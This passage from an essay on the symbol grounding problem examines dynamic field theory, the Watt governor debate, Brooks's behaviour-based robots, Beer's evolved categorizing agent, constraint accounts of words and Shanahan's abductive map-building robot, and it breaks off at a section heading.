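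Peaks can also be wrong, at least in a sense. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, describe a perceptual state as "in error" when its peak remains stable but no longer matches the world. Taddeo and Floridi's robot had no such states, because its symbols stood for whatever internal state it was in. But the field equation does not distinguish an error from a memory. If someone removes a blue cube and the peak for blue persists, the peak could be a false perception or a correct memory, depending on how the rest of the system uses it.

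### Slow patterns and fast neurons

Schöner also uses the physics of lasers to justify describing the mind in terms of populations of neurons instead of single neurons. Atoms in an ordinary lamp emit light at random times. In a laser, light bounces between two mirrors and builds up a long-lasting wave, which stimulates the atoms to emit more light in step with it. Physicists can then replace the equations for some 10²² atoms with a single equation for the strength of the wave, because this slowly changing variable governs, or "enslaves", the fast-changing states of the atoms.

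In *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, Schöner (2019) proposes that brains work in a similar way. Single neurons change within milliseconds, but the activity patterns of populations change over hundreds of milliseconds or seconds. In his view, these slow patterns govern the neurons and cause thought and behaviour, and the same pattern can occur with many different combinations of firing neurons.

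Schöner cites evidence that the activity of small populations of neurons correlates best with behaviour, and that disturbing this activity changes behaviour. But disturbing a population also disturbs its neurons, so these experiments do not show that the pattern governs the neurons. Physicists can derive the laser's slow equation from the fast ones, whereas Schöner offers the claim about brains as a hypothesis. He also accepts that processes spanning many scales might break the separation between slow and fast. A laser's wave governs its atoms without being about anything, so the hypothesis would not explain meaning even if it were right. Any meaning has to come from the connections to the senses and muscles.

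### Why Schöner denies that grounding is a separate problem

Sabinasz, Richter and Schöner (2023), in *Neural dynamic foundations of a theory of higher cognition*, contrast two ways of explaining thought in neural terms. Some researchers look for neural mechanisms that could manipulate symbols, and treat how symbols connect to what they refer to as a separate problem. Sabinasz and colleagues instead start with networks that are already connected to the world, and ask how these could become as flexible as a symbol system.

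They argue that what a population's activity means can depend only on its connections, which ultimately lead to the senses and muscles, because neurons do not send one another messages with meanings attached. In *Short discussion DFT and other theories of cognition*, Schöner concludes that peaks are grounded because they are linked to things in the world, and that they are not arbitrary and so are not symbols in that sense. By contrast, he says, the high-dimensional vectors that some neural theories use as symbols create the grounding problem as soon as something has to be encoded as a vector.

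If this is right, Harnad's problem dissolves, because it assumes that thinking uses tokens with no built-in connection to what they are about. But a connection to the senses is not enough for grounding, because every neuron in a brain has some route to the eyes, and a vector symbol in a brain would then be grounded too. Schöner needs the stronger claim that the connections *preserve* the feature, so that a peak for blue far from the eyes still corresponds to blue things. His theory assumes this, which is plausible for hue and position but harder to justify for language.

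### Finding the right tree

Sabinasz and Schöner (2022), in *A Neural Dynamic Model Perceptually Grounds Nested Noun Phrases*, simulated a network that finds what a phrase describes in a picture. Their example was "the tree right of the tree below the lake and above the house". It is difficult because the same word describes two trees, and one of those trees takes part in three relationships. The network keeps the objects apart by giving each one a number, or index, and does the same for the relationships:

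| Relationship | Concept | Object to find | Reference object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right of | 1 (tree) | 2 (tree) |
| 2 | below | 2 (tree) | 3 (lake) |
| 3 | above | 2 (tree) | 4 (house) |

Peaks in a set of fields store this table. For example, a peak where "object 2" crosses "tree" records that object 2 is a tree. The search then went as follows:

1. The house and the lake had an advantage at first, because the network could find them without finding anything else. The house won the competition. Its concept boosted the parts of the picture that looked like a house, a peak formed there, and the network stored the location under index 4.
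2. Inhibition kept the network from choosing the house again, so it found the lake and stored its location under index 3.
3. It looked for a tree below the lake, checked that this tree was also above the house, and stored its location under index 2.
4. It found the tree to the right of that one.

To check a relation such as "below", the network shifts its map of the scene to put the reference object at the centre. If the reference object is a lake at height 8 and a tree is at height 3, the tree's shifted height is 3 − 8 = −5. Anything with a negative shifted height is below the lake, so one set of connections can recognize "below" wherever the lake is. Competition and inhibition among the fields determine the order of the search, without a program that steps through the phrase.

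Sabinasz and colleagues later added adjectives and verbs, and their network handled a sentence about a blue ball approaching a big tree between a lake and a house. Sabinasz (2025) gives examples that also compare the sizes of two trees. These examples show that the mechanism can work, but Sabinasz and colleagues note that no quantitative data exist on how people ground such phrases.

The designers supplied much of what the network needed. In the 2022 model, a small image-processing network with hand-set weights recognized the objects, and a language system, which Sabinasz and Schöner do not describe, assigned the indices. In the later version, the designers filled in the fields for the phrase before the simulation began and allowed four objects at a time. They chose four to match research on visual working memory, and suspect that the human limit is not much higher.

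"Grounding" a phrase here means finding the thing it describes. The search for a tree succeeds only because the designers had already connected the concept to how trees look, whereas Harnad asked how "tree" comes to be about trees in the first place.

### A robot that paints cubes

Tekülve and Schöner went further by having a simulated robot act on what it perceives. The robot is a vehicle with a camera and an arm, and its task is to paint a canvas a particular colour. Small cubes serve as canvases and taller blocks as paint buckets.

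They organized the robot's network with terms from Searle's philosophy of mind. Perceptions, memories and beliefs are supposed to match the world, while desires, plans and intentions in action are supposed to make the world match them. Each intention has a *condition of satisfaction*, the result that would fulfil it. In the network, a peak for the intention drives an action and also partly activates a second field at the predicted result. When the robot's sensors detect that result, a peak forms in the second field and inhibits the intention, which ends the action and allows the next one to begin.

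In one simulated episode, the robot needed yellow paint. Its memory held the positions of four objects, of which two were yellow and two were tall. Only the yellow bucket matched both cues, so a peak formed at its position and the robot drove there. In a longer sequence, the robot had no suitable canvas in memory and started to explore. It rejected one object of the right colour because that object was a bucket, and eventually found a canvas and painted it. At the end of another episode, a blue canvas turned purple, and detecting this change ended the intention to paint.

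The robot itself learned the rules of colour mixing. Each belief is a node connected to the colours of the paint, the canvas and the result. The connections form by *Hebbian learning*, which strengthens links between units that are active at the same time. If a belief's prediction fails, the network deactivates that belief and learns a new one. The designers supplied the colour concepts, the overall network and the desired colour. Tekülve and Schöner call this a toy scenario and describe its goals as "entirely trivial and static".

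The neural condition of satisfaction is also weaker than Searle's, which is what the world must be like for a belief to be true or an intention to succeed. The robot only compares one activation pattern with another, so it could register success without having painted anything if coloured lighting made a blue canvas look purple.

### What the modeller puts in

In both models, the designers decided which features the fields would represent. The field equation is the same whether *x* stands for hue or for musical pitch, so it doesn't determine what a peak represents. In some of the best-known models, the researchers decide that themselves. One models infants who keep reaching toward a place they reached for earlier. Its peaks represent the direction of movement, but Schöner says it leaves out how the infant's senses produce the inputs and how a peak moves the hand. The modellers matched peaks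 to reaches, much as a reader matches strokes to numbers.

Models that receive camera images avoid this objection, because light determines where the peaks form, regardless of how anyone labels the axis. The painting robot also uses its peaks to find things and act on them, whereas a thermometer does nothing with the level of its mercury. The robot's peaks therefore meet the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two requirements for reference, which is to carry information that the system uses.

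The representation of words is arbitrary in a way that Schöner says peaks are not. A concept such as "tree" is a node, or one entry in a list of concepts, with no natural position along a feature. If the designers swapped the nodes for "tree" and "lake" together with all their connections, the network would behave as before. The indices are just as arbitrary, since either tree could be object 1. Following the linguist Ray Jackendoff, Sabinasz and Schöner themselves describe the structure that stores a phrase as a combination of "ungrounded/symbolically characterized" concepts.

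The network still does not meet Harnad's definition of a formal symbol system, because its rules are in its connections and not in strings of tokens. It does resemble his solution, in which names attach to categories learned from sensory patterns and then combine into descriptions. Dynamic field theory adds an explanation of how this could happen in continuous time, with connections running both ways, so that seeing blue can activate the concept and the concept can guide a search for blue things. This is a real advance on a network that only outputs names, but it makes the theory a detailed version of Harnad's answer, at least for language, and does not show that his question was mistaken.

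### Replies from development and learning

Schöner's main reply to the charge that modellers choose the features is that evolution and development determine them in animals. He holds that cognition inherits its basic properties from the control of movement and perception. A modeller who builds a field for hue therefore stands in for a process that gave animals colour vision. This seems fair for simple features such as hue. But a built-in concept of a tree would already have a meaning, so the theory has to explain how an animal could acquire that concept.

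The simplest kind of learning in the theory is a *memory trace*, which makes a peak more likely to form where earlier peaks have been. In its basic form, it follows the equation

τₘ ∂*m*(*x*, *t*)/∂*t* = −*m*(*x*, *t*) + σ(*u*(*x*, *t*)),

where *m* is the trace and τₘ is longer than τ. The trace grows where the field is active, decays elsewhere, and adds a little to the field's input. It stops changing when no peak is present. This explains why infants may reach toward the old place after someone has hidden a toy in a new one. Because the detection instability can turn a small advantage into a full peak, learning only has to tip the balance. But the trace strengthens whatever was active, so it cannot connect a word to a feature.

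Hebbian learning can make that connection. A child who often hears "blue" while looking at blue things could form a link between the sound and part of a colour field. The link would be arbitrary, as in every human language, but no designer would have to set it. Sabinasz and colleagues say that such learning can explain how concepts get their connections, though their phrase model does not include it. The painting robot shows that learned links can work, but it starts with the colour concepts and learns how colours combine.

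Learning from things that occur together also leaves open what a word is about, as the example of gold and fool's gold showed. The robot's beliefs have a better standard of correctness, because a wrong prediction about paint fails when the paint dries on the canvas, even without a teacher. Its concepts have no such test, and the result doesn't matter to the robot. Schöner can appeal to an infant's needs to explain why some mistakes matter to it, but then the explanation of meaning depends on those needs as well as on the fields.

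## Accounts of perception and action that do without symbols

Schöner's theory keeps representations in the brain and, once it reaches language, uses arbitrary nodes for words. Other researchers have tried to explain perception and action without any internal symbols. Their work supports a short argument that the symbol grounding problem rests on a mistake:

1. The problem arises only for systems that think by manipulating arbitrary internal tokens.
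2. Human and animal cognition does not work that way.
3. Therefore nothing in cognition needs grounding.

If both premises are true, the symbol grounding problem dissolves. But even one person who does algebra with symbols in their head would refute the claim about cognition.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1995) took his best-known example from the steam engine, whose flywheel had to turn at a constant speed although the piston moved irregularly. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) lists the steps a computer could repeat to control the speed. The computer would measure the speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to move the throttle valve, and then move the valve. At each step, the computer would use numbers that stand for something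 in the engine.

James Watt's governor has no such numbers. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop, and the valve opens again. Van Gelder describes the arms with the equation

d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*,

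where θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, *n* is the gearing, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is friction. If the speed stays constant, the arms settle where cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). For arms half a metre long, that is about 57 degrees when the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, and about 66 degrees at 7. But the angle also affects the speed, through the valve, so each is always changing the other.

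It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed. Van Gelder argued that it does not, and the philosopher William Bechtel answered him point by point. Hutson reports the exchange:

| Van Gelder | Bechtel |
|---|---|
| If the angle were a representation, the best explanation of the governor would mention representations. | To understand why the governor works, one has to see that the angle stands in for the speed. |
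| A correlation is not enough for representation. | There is more than a correlation, because the valve uses the angle. |
| The angle lags behind the speed, so the two are not even properly correlated. | A mistaken representation is still a representation. |
| The two-way relationship is too subtle for the concept of representation. | A state can represent something that it also affects. |

The psychologist Tonneau thinks the two probably disagree because they mean different things by "representation". That seems right, since they agree about how the machine works. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by an admirer of van Gelder's argument, adds that information in an animal's surroundings can meet Bechtel's criteria. If so, a theory may involve representations even if it puts nothing in the animal's head to stand in for the world.

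Whoever is right, the angle of the governor's arms is not an arbitrary token. Higher speeds push the arms outward, so nobody could decide that a small angle will stand for a high speed. The governor therefore shows that a machine can do a job that seems to call for calculation without using symbols. It shows much less about thinking, because the engine's speed is always acting on the arms, whereas people can think about things that are absent.

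### Brooks's robots

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) applied a similar idea to robots. His *physical grounding hypothesis* is that an intelligent system must have representations grounded in the physical world, which requires connecting it to the world through sensors and motors. He wrote that researchers who do this soon find they don't need traditional symbolic representations, because "the world is its own best model". A robot can look again instead of keeping an internal description up to date.

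Brooks's group at MIT built each robot's control system in layers, each connecting sensing to action. The lowest layer of a robot called Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. A wall one metre to the left would push four times as hard as a wall two metres to the right, so Allen would move right. Another layer made it wander randomly, and a third made it head for distant places. Allen would sit in the middle of a room and scurry away when someone approached, although nothing in it stood for a person.

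Herbert, a more ambitious robot, collected empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviour modules did not send messages to one another. One module used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can. The arm modules began to reach when they detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Because the hand did not depend on any plan, Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it.

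Herbert is good evidence that an orderly sequence of actions doesn't require an internal list of steps. Another of the robots, Toto, is a harder case for accounts without representations. Toto had a supply of identical modules, and each time it came across a new landmark, such as a corridor, an unused module became that landmark's "place". Links formed between the modules for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activation spread along the links from the goal's module and guided the robot there.

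Brooks emphasizes that this map has no central data structure. But when Toto sets off for a corridor beyond the range of its sonar, something inside it stands in for the corridor. Which module does this is also arbitrary, just as it was arbitrary which tree counted as object 1 in Sabinasz and Schöner's network. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional artificial intelligence, and differ from it in lacking central control. This fits Brooks's own hypothesis, which calls for representations that are grounded.

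Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and fish about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reason must be rather simple once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings. He acknowledged that the rapid progress after symbols appeared could instead mean that they were the key invention, but replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair comparison of robots in 1990, but the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty. Language models have since become fluent without first learning to move around.

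Critics often objected that Brooks's approach could not do some particular task. He replied that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains, and that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This is a good defence of a research programme, which can add abilities one at a time. It does not help the argument that the grounding problem dissolves, because that argument has to account for everything people can do, including playing chess.

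### Seeing as a skill

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë (2001) extended to human vision the idea of using the world as a model. In their view, people see by exploring their surroundings with a practical grasp of how their sensations change as they move. They call these patterns of change *sensorimotor contingencies*. The patterns also distinguish the senses, since closing your eyes changes what you see but not what you hear. In *Active Categorical Perception of Object Shapes in a Simulated Anthropomorphic Robotic Arm*, Tuci, Massera and Nolfi describe this general approach as the idea that "perceiving is a way of acting" rather than constructing an internal representation.

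A van 2 metres wide and 10 metres away takes up about as much of your view as a building 20 metres wide and 100 metres away, because the ratio of width to distance is 0.2 for both. If you walk one metre forward, the van's ratio rises by 11 percent, to 2/9, while the building's rises by only 1 percent, to 20/99. Someone who has mastered this difference can tell a near van from a distant building by moving, without forming a model of the street.

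The account gives a good reason to doubt that the brain needs a detailed inner picture, and it does not require arbitrary tokens. Whether it removes representation altogether is less clear. Someone who is ready for the van to loom is in a different state from someone who is ready for it to stay about the same size, and either may be wrong. The perceiver's readiness therefore seems to have content, although it is nothing like a picture or a word.

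### An agent that catches circles

In work published in 2003, Randall Beer, who studies simulated animals, tested whether an agent could sort things into categories without the internal labels that the task seems to call for. Harnad's own solution depends on this kind of sorting. Beer's simulated agent moves left and right along the ground while objects fall toward it one at a time. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses them with seven rays that fan out upward, each of which gives a stronger signal the closer the object it hits.

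The rays feed a small network that drives two opposing motors. The state *y*ᵢ of each neuron changes according to

τᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*y*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ) + *s*ᵢ*I*ᵢ,

where τᵢ sets the neuron's speed, *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, *b*ⱼ is a bias, and *s*ᵢ*I*ᵢ is the weighted input from the senses. These are much the same terms as in Schöner's field equation, so the mathematics does not decide whether a theory includes representations.

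Beer used simulated evolution to set the connections, starting with random networks and repeatedly copying and varying the ones with the highest scores. An agent scored 1 − *d* for a circle and *d* for a diamond, where *d* is the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of a trial, scaled to run from 0 to 1. An agent that ran to every object would score 1 for each circle and 0 for each diamond, averaging only 0.5 over equal numbers of both.

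The successful agent moved under the object, scanned it by moving back and forth, and then either stayed under it or veered away. Beer also swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall. After an early swap, the agent treated the object as the new shape, and after a late one, as the original. When the swap came in between, the result depended on the details of the trial. The agent therefore did not decide at a single moment, unlike a program that assigns a label and then acts on it.

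Beer explained this by analysing the agent and its surroundings as one system. The agent's sensory input at any moment determines the state toward which its network tends. But the input changes as the agent moves, so the target state shifts before the network reaches it. The state the network ends up in depends on the whole history of the agent's movements and sensory input. Beer concluded that the categorizing is a property of the network, body and object together, not of a circle detector inside the network.

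Later experiments support the emphasis on movement. Perceptual ambiguity occurs when identical sensory states call for different responses, and choosing the right one seems to require memory. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* describes simulated agents that could choose correctly even without internal memory.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark praised Beer's analysis as a tour de force and described it as an attempt to begin explaining "minimally cognitive behaviors" in dynamical terms. Fitzpatrick, who examined an earlier version of the agent, says in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* that Beer hoped such analyses would provide evidence about the role of representation in cognition. The agent does provide some evidence, because it shows that a system can sort things without an internal label for each category.

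Beer's experiment doesn't show that the agent has a category of circles. Catching a diamond counted as a mistake only because Beer scored it that way. In a later replication by other researchers, the circles were 30 units across and the diamonds had sides of 30, which made them about 42 units wide. An agent could therefore succeed by catching the narrower objects, and we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was sorting by shape or by width.

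### Do only arbitrary tokens need grounding?

The governor, the robots and Beer's agent support the claim that some intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on arbitrary tokens. The argument that the grounding problem dissolves also assumes that only arbitrary tokens need grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière's vector grounding problem is a strong reason to reject this assumption, because non-arbitrary states can still need something to connect them to the world.

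Someone could repair the argument by saying that the problem arises only for systems with internal *representations* of any kind, and that cognition has none. But that claim about cognition is much harder to defend. Toto counts against it, and so does van Gelder's view, which does not reject representations in general. Hutson quotes him as saying that the dynamical approach offers a chance to reconceive them, for instance as attractors or paths through a state space.

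Hutson cites research by Skarda and Freeman, who recorded electrical activity from the olfactory bulbs of rabbits. The activity was chaotic before a rabbit smelled anything. When the rabbit smelled an odour it had learned, the activity settled into a repeating cycle specific to that odour. A separate chaotic state let the rabbit treat an unfamiliar smell as new without searching through the familiar ones. These patterns are not tokens, and no explicit rules govern them, but one can still ask why a pattern triggered by the smell of bananas is about bananas rather than anything else that smells like them.

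### Thinking about things that are absent

In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that examples such as the governor are too easy. They called some problems *representation-hungry*, because it is hard to see how anyone could solve them without internal stand-ins. One kind involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, as when someone plans next week's journey. The other involves things that share no simple physical feature. For example, someone asked to rescue the valuables from a burning house might take a passport and a wedding ring. Nothing in the light from these objects marks both as valuable, so the person must respond to something more abstract.

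Even active perception can raise the symbol grounding problem. In *Revisiting Active Perception*, Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016) define an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wishes to sense something, then chooses what to sense and works out how, when and where. They contrast this with the later theory of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive their surroundings directly, without processing information. In their example, a robot needs a knife to make a Greek salad. If it can't see one, it may move itself or other objects and find the knife behind a bowl. Until then, the knife has no effect on the robot's camera, so something else has to guide the search.

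Hutson thinks that a system can take account of future states only by representing them. Beer accepts that an agent needs internal states to be more than purely reactive, but he does not equate these with representations. He has a point, since a kettle that is still warm has an internal state left over from the past but represents nothing. But a traveller's plan to catch the 9:15 train can be mistaken if the railway has cancelled that train, and calling the plan an internal state does not explain what makes it about that train.

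Opponents of internal symbols have a better reply for mathematics. Someone multiplying 47 by 6 on paper multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4, then adds the 4 to 4 × 6 to get 28, giving the answer 282. At each step, the person responds to a few visible marks, and the rest is stored on the paper. The person and the paper together implement a formal system, even if the person's brain alone does not contain one. People may first learn to do such sums this way, although many later manage without paper.

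### Words as constraints

Marks on paper and spoken words are arbitrary tokens, so a theory that removes symbols from the brain still has to explain how people can mean something by the words they say and write. Harnad recognized this in *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*. He accepts that there may be no internal symbols behind people's ability to use language, and says that a robot without any would still deserve to pass if it could do everything people can. He would still want to know how the robot's words were connected to the things it talked about.

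The psychologist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi answers that words are constraints on what people do together, an idea related to the biologist Howard Pattee's theory of constraints. Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, explain it using two timescales. A conversation changes from moment to moment, whereas words change slowly and can be reused, so they can constrain how the conversation goes. For example, when two people are carrying a sofa and one calls "left", the word rules out most of what the other might have done next. The listener doesn't have to match the word with an object first.

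This reverses Harnad's question of how symbols become connected to the world. If words begin as part of what people are doing, they are connected to it from the start. Rączaszek-Leonardi therefore asks how a form can become partly "ungrounded" from the stream of events, so that people can manipulate it by rules. With the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and others, she suggests that this happens in infancy, when words that at first guided interaction directly begin to function partly through their relations to one another.

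Gregoromichelaki and Mills like the idea of constraints but think Deacon's version revives the grounding problem. Deacon uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between a sign, its object and its interpretation. Gregoromichelaki and Mills argue that once a sign and its object are separate, something has to join them again. They prefer to start from processes instead of things, and to treat words, like gestures, as cues to possible actions. On their account, understanding an utterance means anticipating what one could do or say next, and people normally perceive what an utterance is for before they notice its form. They conclude that words need no separate grounding.

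They argue that the abilities of language models show that linguistic forms are more than shapes with no meaning until they are linked to the world. They deny that the models merely simulate an understanding of language, though they note that most models do not keep learning from their conversations after training. But Harnad can explain the same success by the regularities of language itself, so it does not show which account is right.

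The constraint account explains "left" well, and better than a theory that starts by matching words with objects. It also allows for mistakes, since an anticipation can fail. But someone who hears an unfamiliar language doesn't perceive what the utterances are for, and has to learn it. A large part of what Harnad meant by grounding is explaining how that learning connects "horse" with horses, instead of with ponies or saddles.

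Words also do more than guide what happens next. If you tell a friend that Napoleon's horse Marengo was grey, your friend may nod and change the subject, just as if you had said brown. But the truth of the statement depends on the colour of a horse that died in the nineteenth century. Gregoromichelaki and Mills could reply that a false statement would eventually disappoint someone who looked at the paintings. That reply doesn't cover the many horses whose colour was never recorded, though statements about their colour are still true or false.

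## How Shanahan's robots infer objects from sensor data

Theories that do without internal symbols have trouble with absent things, such as a knife hidden behind a bowl. Murray Shanahan instead had robots describe the objects around them in formal logic. A planning program could then use the description to steer the robot around an obstacle it no longer sensed.

Shanahan wanted to revive the ideals of the Shakey project, whose robot reasoned about the world by manipulating sentences. He offers the work in *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation* (1996) as an answer to Brooks, who had complained that researchers in this tradition spent much of their energy on anomalies in formal systems that nobody used for a practical task. If a robot acts on explicit descriptions, its designers can explain its successes and failures by checking whether the descriptions were correct and whether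 the robot reasoned properly from them.

### Explaining sensor data

Abduction is inference from data to a hypothesis that would explain them. In Shanahan's framework, the data are a set of sentences Γ about what the sensors registered. A background theory Σ describes how objects affect the sensors. The task is to find a description Δ of objects, with their shapes and locations, such that

Σ ∧ Δ ⊨ Γ, and Σ ∧ Δ is consistent.

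The symbol ⊨ means that Γ must be true whenever Σ and Δ are true. Consistency matters because a contradiction entails every sentence, so a self-contradictory Δ would "explain" any data. Δ must also use only a permitted vocabulary of objects, shapes and places, because otherwise Γ could serve as its own explanation.

One can use the same theory to deduce what the sensors should register from a map of the objects and a record of the robot's movements. One can also use it for abduction, which here means looking for a map that, together with the movements, would entail the sensor data. Unlike deduction from true premises, abduction can lead to a false conclusion, because several maps may entail the same data and at most one of them is true.

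### Reasoning about events

A collision is an event, so Σ needs a way of reasoning about events and their effects. Shanahan uses the *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, describes it as logical machinery that infers what is true at each time from a record of what happened when and a list of what events do. For a simple robot, some of the statements look like this:

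| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Happens(Go, 0) | The robot starts its motors at time 0 |
| Initiates(Go, Moving, *t*) | Starting the motors sets the robot moving |
| Terminates(Bump, Moving, *t*) | A collision stops the robot |
| HoldsAt(Moving, 1) | The robot is moving at time 1 |

The last statement follows from the first two if nothing stopped the robot between times 0 and 1. In general, a property holds if an earlier event started it and no event since has ended it.

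It is difficult to show that no event has ended a state. In a standard example, someone loads a gun, someone sneezes, and then someone fires the gun at a victim. We conclude that the victim dies, but this doesn't follow logically unless we also state that sneezing leaves the gun loaded. Listing every such non-effect of every event would be impractical, and the problem of avoiding such a list is called the *frame problem*. Shanahan solves it with circumscription, which here amounts to assuming that only the described events happened and that they had only the described effects.

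His theory of space similarly assumes by default that a place is empty unless the map puts an object there. The robot's own position changes continuously while the robot moves, so starting the motors exempts the position from the assumption that things stay as they are. A formula then gives the position at each moment until the robot stops or hits something.

### A robot that bumps into things

The 1996 robot was a Rug Warrior, a small, cheap wheeled machine with three bump switches around its edge, two of them facing forward. A collision on the left closes one forward switch, a collision on the right closes the other, and a collision within about 12 degrees of straight ahead closes both.

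In the example that Shanahan, in *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation*, works through in a shorter version of the paper, the robot drives, stops, turns left by 90 degrees and drives on until it hits an obstacle, A. A single straight run shows the same reasoning with easier numbers:

1. The robot is a disc of radius 0.5 centred at the point (1, 1). It faces north and sets off at time 0, at a speed of one unit of distance per unit of time.
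2. The data Γ are that both forward switches closed at time 2 and that neither closed at any other time.
3. By time 2 the robot's centre has reached (1, 3), so its front is at (1, 3.5).
4. The hypothesis Δ is that an object A has filled the region 0 < *x* < 2, 3.5 < *y* < 4.5 from the start.

We can check the hypothesis by deducing the data from it. Space is empty apart from A, so nothing stops the robot before time 2. At time 2 it touches A and can go no further, which causes a bump. The contact is straight ahead, so both switches close. The bump also ends the movement, so there are no later collisions.

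Without the requirement that the switches closed at no other time, a map of a longer journey could include a phantom obstacle that the robot hit earlier, as long as the map also shifted the other obstacles to make up for the interruption.

The robot draws the name "A" from a stock of unused names. Shanahan says A is grounded in Harnad's sense, though this depends on whether the symbol means anything to the robot.

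The theory treats a collision and the closing of a switch as separate events, although the example would work without the distinction. A broken switch can miss a collision, as the longer version notes, and a raindrop can close a contact when no collision has occurred. Shanahan regards the distinction as a basic principle. The designers build in the assumption that an external world exists and has physical laws, and that the sensors have only imperfect access to it. The robot therefore never has to infer that solid objects exist or that they block its way, only which objects there are and where. It does this using concepts of space, time and causation that Shanahan calls innate.

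### Too many maps

Obstacle A is one of infinitely many explanations. The robot touched it at a single point, so a wall ten units long would explain the data just as well. Shanahan gives the bizarre example of a single object that fills all of space except for a tunnel exactly the shape of the robot's path.

One response is to accept only Shanahan's *cautious explanation*, which says that at least one of the candidate maps is correct. In the straight run, the robot can then conclude little more than that there is something solid at the point (1, 3.5). This is safe, but it doesn't establish whether the robot can get past on the left. The alternative is to prefer some maps to others. Shanahan suggests assuming that collision points close together belong to one object, but leaves such preferences for later work.

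Real wheels also slip. To allow for this, Shanahan lets the robot's true position lie anywhere in a circle around its calculated position. If the robot travels a distance *d* in a straight line, the circle has a radius of ε*d*, where ε measures how unreliable the motors are. With ε = 0.05, ten units of travel produce a circle of radius 0.5, which is as big as the robot. Each circle is relative to the robot's true position at the start of that stretch, so the robot can know two areas in detail and be unsure only of how they lie relative to each other.

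With unreliable motors, no map entails the exact moment of a collision, so Shanahan weakens the definition. A map now explains the data if the data are consistent with the map and the theory together. An empty map still cannot explain a collision, because the robot would have nothing to hit. He proves that the two definitions agree when ε is 0 and the locations and shapes of the known objects are fully specified.

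### What the first robot did

Shanahan proved that a map-building algorithm was correct by this definition, and wrote a program based on it. The map was a grid of cells marking which places were occupied. In preliminary experiments, the Rug Warrior explored an enclosure while a separate system, designed in Brooks's style, controlled it. The robot recorded its movements and collisions, and the program processed the record afterwards. The robot did not use the map to decide where to go.

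The program did not reason with logical sentences either. In the published review discussion of *A Logical Account of the Common Sense Informatic Situation*, a later presentation of the same work, Shanahan says that the logic served only to specify what the program should compute. The experiments therefore show that one can build a useful program to that specification, but they only weakly support the idea of a robot that thinks in sentences. A referee also asked whether anyone had carried out the experiments systematically, and what the outcomes were. Shanahan's *Reinventing Shakey* describes a later system that comes closer to the original aim, since it used automated theorem proving to control a real robot and alternated between sensing, planning and acting.

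Another reviewer, Paulo Santos, pointed out that finding explanations by abduction can be NP-hard, like finding the smallest grounding set of a dictionary. Shanahan answered that such results describe the worst case, and that a robot should never reason for long without checking its sensors again. This is sensible engineering, but the robot may give up before finding a good explanation that exists.

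Santos also asked what happens if no map explains the data, and Shanahan replied that the robot is then stuck. This could easily happen to the Rug Warrior, because the 1996 theory covered only fixed obstacles. If the robot bumped into someone's foot and later drove freely over the same spot, no map of fixed obstacles could explain both events.

### Sensing for a reason

The Rug Warrior's perception was passive because its map was a by-product of wherever it happened to go. Bajcsy and colleagues define an active perceiver as an agent that has a reason for sensing and chooses what, how, when and where to sense accordingly. They concede that almost any robot meets some part of this definition, but the reason for sensing distinguishes active perception. That reason is an expectation that comes from the agent's current state and that sensing can test, so a robot that repeats a preset routine does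 not qualify.

Bajcsy and colleagues illustrate this with the first people to see constellations. Once these people noticed a few stars that looked like part of something familiar, they could search for others to complete the pattern. The search would have made no sense without a guess about what the pattern was.

The definition is broad about how an agent may act. In 1988, Aloimonos and two colleagues described controlling the geometry of the sensors, as a robot does when it moves a camera. Bajcsy and colleagues also include *priming*, in which the agent adjusts its own processing to respond more readily to what it expects, so a robot can perceive actively without moving.

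Shanahan's work on vision depends on priming. *A Logical Account of Perception Incorporating Feedback and Expectation* (2002) explains why the definition that worked for bump switches does not work for cameras. The definition requires an explanation of all the data, and a picture of a cluttered table contains far too many marks and shadows for that. It also lets information flow only from the sensors to the description, so what the robot believes cannot affect how it processes the image.

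His remedy is a loop of three steps:

1. Generate competing hypotheses that would explain the sensor data.
2. Work out what else each hypothesis leads one to expect.
3. Act to find out whether these expectations are right, and so rule out one or more of the hypotheses.

In the third step, the robot's actions can range from changing a setting in its image-processing software to carrying out a plan to get information, such as finding a telephone directory and looking up a number. Moving a camera falls between these. Shanahan means the theory to cover all of these actions, although his worked examples only change how the software treats the image.

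### The ambiguous block

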